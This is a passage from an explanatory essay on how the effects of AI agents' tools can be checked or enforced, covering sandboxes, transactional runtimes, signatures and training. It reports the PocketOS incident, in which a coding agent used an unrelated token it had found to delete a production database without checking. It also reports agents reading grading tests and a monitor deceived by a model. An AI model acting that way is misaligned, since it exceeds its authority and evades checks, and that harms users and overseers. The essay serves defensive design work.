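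A check's independence depends on where the evidence comes from as well as who evaluates it. A provider that misreports an effect can misreport the read-back too. Its deletion tool can return "ok" and its lookup tool an old copy of the record. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls a check self-attested if the party being checked controls the value the check reads. Such a check can always be fooled, because a faulty party can supply a value that passes. SilentGuard's sums have this weakness. A provider that reports 90 samples that passed, 10 that didn't and 100 in total will satisfy the check even if the true figures are 60 and 40.

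Suppose that 50 of 1,000 success messages are false, 40 by accident and 10 because the provider is lying. A read-back through the provider catches 90% of the accidental ones and none of the lies, which leaves 14 false messages undetected. A second read-back through the same provider leaves at least 10, however good it is. If the second check uses a bank's own records and catches 90% of both kinds, one or two remain.

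Several systems seek evidence from outside the party being checked. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's log omits a message the agent sent, but a gateway between the agent and the outside world has recorded it. This works only if every message must pass through the gateway. *AgentSpy* (2026) examined what coding agents did while solving tasks. In six tasks, the agent had read the test files that would be used to grade its work. A correct final answer would not have revealed this.

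In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a request signs a receipt, so a dishonest agent can't invent or alter the record. The receipt doesn't protect the user if the service is itself the tool provider under suspicion, because its signature proves only that it made the claim, not that the claim is true.

### Where checking fails

A check can rule out effects only in the places it examines, and the user can't monitor every place where effects occur. If `write_file` runs on the user's computer, a record of network traffic will show the message to the metrics service. If it runs on the provider's server, the user has already sent the text there, and no local check can show who else receives it.

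Effects can also appear after the check. For example, a free trial may turn into a paid subscription a month later. A second comparison then might reveal the charge, but it would also include a month of unrelated changes.

Checking can change something. Opening an email to confirm that it arrived may mark it as read, and a trial call to a payment tool makes a real payment unless the tool is connected to a test account. SilentGuard sends up to six extra queries for each filtered count. The provider can see these queries and may charge for them. SilentGuard also repeats a failed call once. In one test by Dip and colleagues, these retries caused an average of 0.24 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 2.36 for a simpler method that sent every call twice.

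If an action is irreversible, only checks made beforehand can protect the user. Comparing snapshots would have shown Grigorev exactly what he had lost, but he couldn't have used them to recover it unless the first was also a usable backup. An agent can sometimes reduce the risk by starting small. Before emailing 500 customers, for example, it can send the message to the user's own address and look at what arrives.

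Finally, a checker may share the agent's mistaken belief, as the Anthropic monitor did when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. The verifier in *Task-State Governance* (2026) receives none of the agent's reasoning. It checks fresh screenshots for evidence that the intended change happened and that protected fields kept their old values.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from a verifier doesn't help if the mistake is in the postcondition, the claim the verifier is asked to check. Suppose an agent has copied the wrong account number from an invoice and asks a verifier to confirm that $500 reached that account. The verifier checks the bank's own records and correctly answers "true". To catch the error, the verifier would have to read the account number from the original invoice instead of taking it from the agent.

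## How can a declared effect be guaranteed instead of believed?

Restricting what a tool can do can guarantee a claim about its effects, even if the provider is careless or dishonest. For example, an agent doesn't need to believe the label "read-only" if the tool has no way to write to the database. A check gives the agent only evidence about an effect, and that evidence can be wrong.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers distinguish hints, such as the protocol's safety labels, from contracts. A hint can usefully inform a decision even if it is sometimes wrong. A contract is a claim that something like a login system or a firewall enforces.

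Let $P$ be the set of effects that the enforcing software permits. Whatever the tool's code contains, its actual effects $A$ must lie within $P$. If the declaration $D$ covers everything in $P$, then

$$A \subseteq P \subseteq D,$$

and the declaration is complete, even though nobody has worked out what $A$ is.

Suppose the weather tool runs on the user's computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment that lets it contact only one weather service and prevents it from writing files. The tool then can't save the city on the computer or report the query to an analytics company, but the weather service still receives the city and may store it. The agent has to trust the sandbox instead of the tool's provider. This is usually better, because one sandbox can restrict thousands of tools and its maker gains nothing from their hidden effects.

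### What each kind of enforcement makes true

| Enforcement | Claim it makes true | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials | "This cannot write" | The tool copies what it reads to somebody else |
| Blocked network access | "This sends nothing out" | The tool deletes local files |
| Narrow permissions | "This affects only the test environment" | The tool damages the test environment |
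| Idempotency keys | "Repeating this request changes nothing further" | The first request was wrong |
| Staged actions | "Nothing happens until the action is released" | Somebody releases a harmful action |
| Compensating actions | "A later action can reverse this" | Other people have already reacted to it |

A database rejects any change attempted with read-only credentials, whatever query the tool sends. The "safe" SQL tool in Shi and colleagues' survey could not have deleted a salary record if its user had given it read-only credentials. Some services don't offer them. Datta (2026) writes in *Railway's security incident* that credentials for the database service Prisma Postgres can't be made read-only or restricted to certain tables, so anyone who obtains them can read and change everything.

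An idempotency key protects the user from an agent that retries too eagerly, but only if the service that receives the request honors the key. A database's access rules limit a tool more reliably than that, if somebody other than the tool's provider runs the database.

Compensating actions give the weakest guarantee. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a sequence of steps in which each step has its own action to undo it, such as a refund for a payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls compensation weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures. A company can apologize for an email, but the recipient has still read it.

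### The PocketOS incident

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. The database was on a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, a cloud hosting company.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage website addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation.

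When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. An explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of why a model acted, but this one fits the events. A token restricted to staging would have made the guess true. The agent also admitted to breaking its safety rules, but the rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, and did not cover storage volumes. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the services an agent calls must enforce the rules.

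Railway agrees with most of the sequence of events but describes its product differently. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request had a valid token, so Railway's interface executed it as it would for any automated script. Crane had complained that customers could not restrict tokens at all. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process made it too easy to create one with full access.

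Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and he doesn't mention any that permit only certain operations. Crane needed a token that could only change website addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live system, even Railway's narrowest token might have let the agent delete the live database.

Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through the website, but the agent's request went through an older programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. Had it been in place, Crane could have cancelled the deletion after the agent's wrong guess.

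Early reports described the data as lost. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups had disappeared too, and that he had restored a three-month-old copy. Meanwhile, his customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway says it also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

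Railway recovered the database from its backups. Crane said Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of learning about the problem, and the chief executive gave the same figure to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still reports that Crane ended up with the three-month-old copy, but that seems to have been his temporary solution. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the case.

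### Holding back effects until a task is finished

A provider can delay its own deletions, but an agent's task may involve several providers. A transactional runtime is software between the agent and its tools that groups related actions and decides when they become final. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system through the example of a holiday booking, in which an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email.

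A small program called an adapter sits in front of each tool. It identifies the resources a call will touch, attaches an idempotency key and assigns the effect to a class. File changes and reservations are usually reversible, while emails and bank transfers are not. The booking then goes through these steps:

1. The agent makes the three reservations. Atomix lets them through immediately, because it can cancel them later, and passes the real confirmations to the agent.
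2. The agent sends the email. The adapter holds it back and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. The program coordinating the agent seals the transaction, so that nobody can add further actions to it.
4. Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same reservations has finished. It also checks that nothing the agent read has changed in the meantime.
5. If everything is in order, Atomix commits the transaction, which means that it sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If a step has failed, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

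The waiting rule in step 4 uses a running order. Let $e(T)$ be the place of transaction $T$ in that order, and let $F(r)$ be the point before which all work on resource $r$ has finished. Atomix can commit $T$ only when

$$F(r) \geq e(T)$$

for every resource $r$ that $T$ has read or may change. This matters when several agents share a resource. In one test, four agents tried to cancel or change the same shop orders at once. Without protection, they caused about five conflicts per run, such as a change to an order that another agent had already cancelled. With Atomix there were none in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait for one another even when they were working on different orders.

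Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether an email could go out from a task that later failed. They ran 500 such tasks with each method, divided into five groups by cause of failure.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo each step afterwards | 400 |
| Restore the agent's saved state and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

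In a matching set of 500 tasks where the email should have gone out, every method sent it. Two other methods also let no unwanted emails through, but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix's advantage was smaller when the aim was only to finish a task despite faults. In simulated retail work by GPT-4.1, now an old model, each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind when it used Atomix, and 16 when it used restoring and replaying, a difference that is not statistically significant. It completed at most two with any of the other methods.

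The guarantees depend on three assumptions: that every action goes through an adapter, that the adapter describes the action correctly, and that the coordinating program reports finished work accurately. The PocketOS agent would have violated the first, because it sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found. As the last row of the table shows, Atomix allowed conflicts in 66 of 200 trials when an adapter violated the second by naming too few of the resources a call would touch. An adapter that named too many resources only slowed Atomix down.

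Mohammadi and colleagues write that Atomix "enforces the metadata it is given". If a developer copies an effect's class from a provider's false label, Atomix will apply the wrong rule. Someone still has to find out what the tool does, but one correct adapter then protects every later call.

A transaction can also run its steps in the right order and still carry out invalid actions. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid actions, and none once a program was added to check their content. It also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If it sends an email and the bank then rejects a transfer, it can only report that the work is half done.

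*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that appears only when several steps combine. For example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log that contains a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks routine. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole chain and can detect that the message came from a secret.

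Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in Chen and colleagues' test before they took effect. Imitations of existing defences, which mostly examine one call or message at a time, stopped 14. The researchers designed Cordon around this kind of risk, so the comparison is better evidence of what single-call checks miss than of how often Cordon would miss something in ordinary use.

### What a signature proves

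A provider can sign a tool's description cryptographically. It creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It signs the description with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes a signature that covers a tool's name, description, input format, version number and required permissions. The host checks the signature before using the tool. If the provider changes the definition, it has to issue a new version, and the user has to approve the tool again. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends checking the signature both when the host loads a tool and when the agent calls it.

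This prevents an outsider from altering the description and the provider from replacing it unnoticed after the user has approved it. It doesn't show that the description is true, since a signature on "this tool stores nothing" proves only that the provider made the promise. That can still be useful, because a provider caught breaking the promise can't deny having made it, and so has more reputation to lose.

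The signature also doesn't cover code that runs on the provider's own server. *ETDI* argues that a change in what the tool does would require a new version, but this relies on the provider issuing one. A dishonest provider could change the code without changing the signed description.

Pinning the software itself gives more protection. The host accepts only one exact version of a program that runs on the user's machine, so neither the code nor the description can change without approval. This would have helped users of `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send email through the company Postmark. Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, says the package's author built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. The security company Koi found that a single added line of code copied the emails.

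Users who insisted on Postmark's own signature would have discovered that the package wasn't official. But a signature from its actual author might have reassured them. Koi reports that he used his real name and had many legitimate projects, and he could have signed the harmful version as easily as the others. Users who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the extra line, but they would also have missed fixes for honest mistakes, so somebody has to examine each new version before moving the pin.

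### Training a model to respect declared effects

Instead of restricting the tools, a developer can train the model to act on accurate declarations. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has a machine-readable declaration that states its effect, whether the tool is idempotent, and which resources it reads and changes.

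| Declared effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Find a calendar event | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move an event | Read the current details first |
| Destructive | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

"Destructive" includes anything that reaches other people or moves money, which avoids the ambiguity in MCP's definition about whether a payment merely adds something. A program replays an agent's calls and compares them with the declarations, so it can identify an unconfirmed deletion or a repeated payment without using another model as a judge.

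Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on correct solutions to office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. After training, the main model, Qwen3-4B, solved 99% of familiar kinds of task, up from 53%. On a harder set with new kinds of task and distracting tools, it solved about 81%, up from 52%. The untrained model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 familiar tasks, and the first trained version made none.

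The trained model also solved more tasks in an online shop with tools it had never seen, but it asked for confirmation less often than before training.

| Version of the model | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effects written in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained also to decline when the offered tools don't fit | 73.9% | 64 |

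This is probably because most versions of the model never saw the declarations. The researchers used them to check the agent's behaviour, while the model saw each tool's name, description and inputs. It could therefore learn to ask before calling `send_email` without learning to ask before every irreversible action. The version in the third row did see the declared effects, and the researchers had renamed the tools in a third of its office examples so that it would rely less on their names. The fall from 24 to 19 is too small to rule out chance. Models from two other families also became less careful in the shop after training.

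EffectWorld defines its simulated tools and their declared effects together, so the declarations are true by construction. The experiment therefore tests whether a model respects accurate declarations, but not whether it can detect false ones. If someone mislabelled a destructive tool as "read", the safety check would not flag an unconfirmed call. A model that had fully learned to act on declarations would be easier to mislead than one that ignored them.

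### Who should carry the burden?

Providers are in the best position to make mistakes reversible. When Railway added a delay to deletions made through its programming interface, it protected every customer at once, including those whose agents had no safeguards. A host could have held back the request only if the agent had sent it through the host's own controls. Honest providers can also declare effects with little work. Kovalenko and Redchych needed only an effect type, an idempotence flag and a list of resources for each tool. However, a provider's safeguards protect the user only against the agent's mistakes, and the user still has to trust the provider.

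Registries can confirm who published a tool, keep old versions available and show what has changed. They could also run a checker such as DCIChecker on every new version, so that thousands of hosts wouldn't have to repeat the work. Registries can't inspect the code on a remote server, so a "verified" mark on a remote tool should cover only the publisher's identity.

The host is the best place to enforce limits on a tool whose provider may be dishonest, because it acts on the user's behalf and can withhold credentials, block connections and hold back messages whatever the tool's description says. But most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues studied don't ask the user for approval by default. Demand is part of the reason. The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents find confirmation prompts a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more labels. Only about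 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, one of the few such restrictions in wide use.

Guaranteeing an action's effects should depend as little as possible on the model, because training and written rules only make careful behaviour more likely. Some dependence on the model will always remain. For example, a permission system can limit an agent to payments under $500, but that limit doesn't ensure that the agent pays the right person.

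None of the four can enforce a remote provider's promise to delete the data it receives. If the user can't accept the risk that the provider keeps a document, the host has to stop the agent from sending it.
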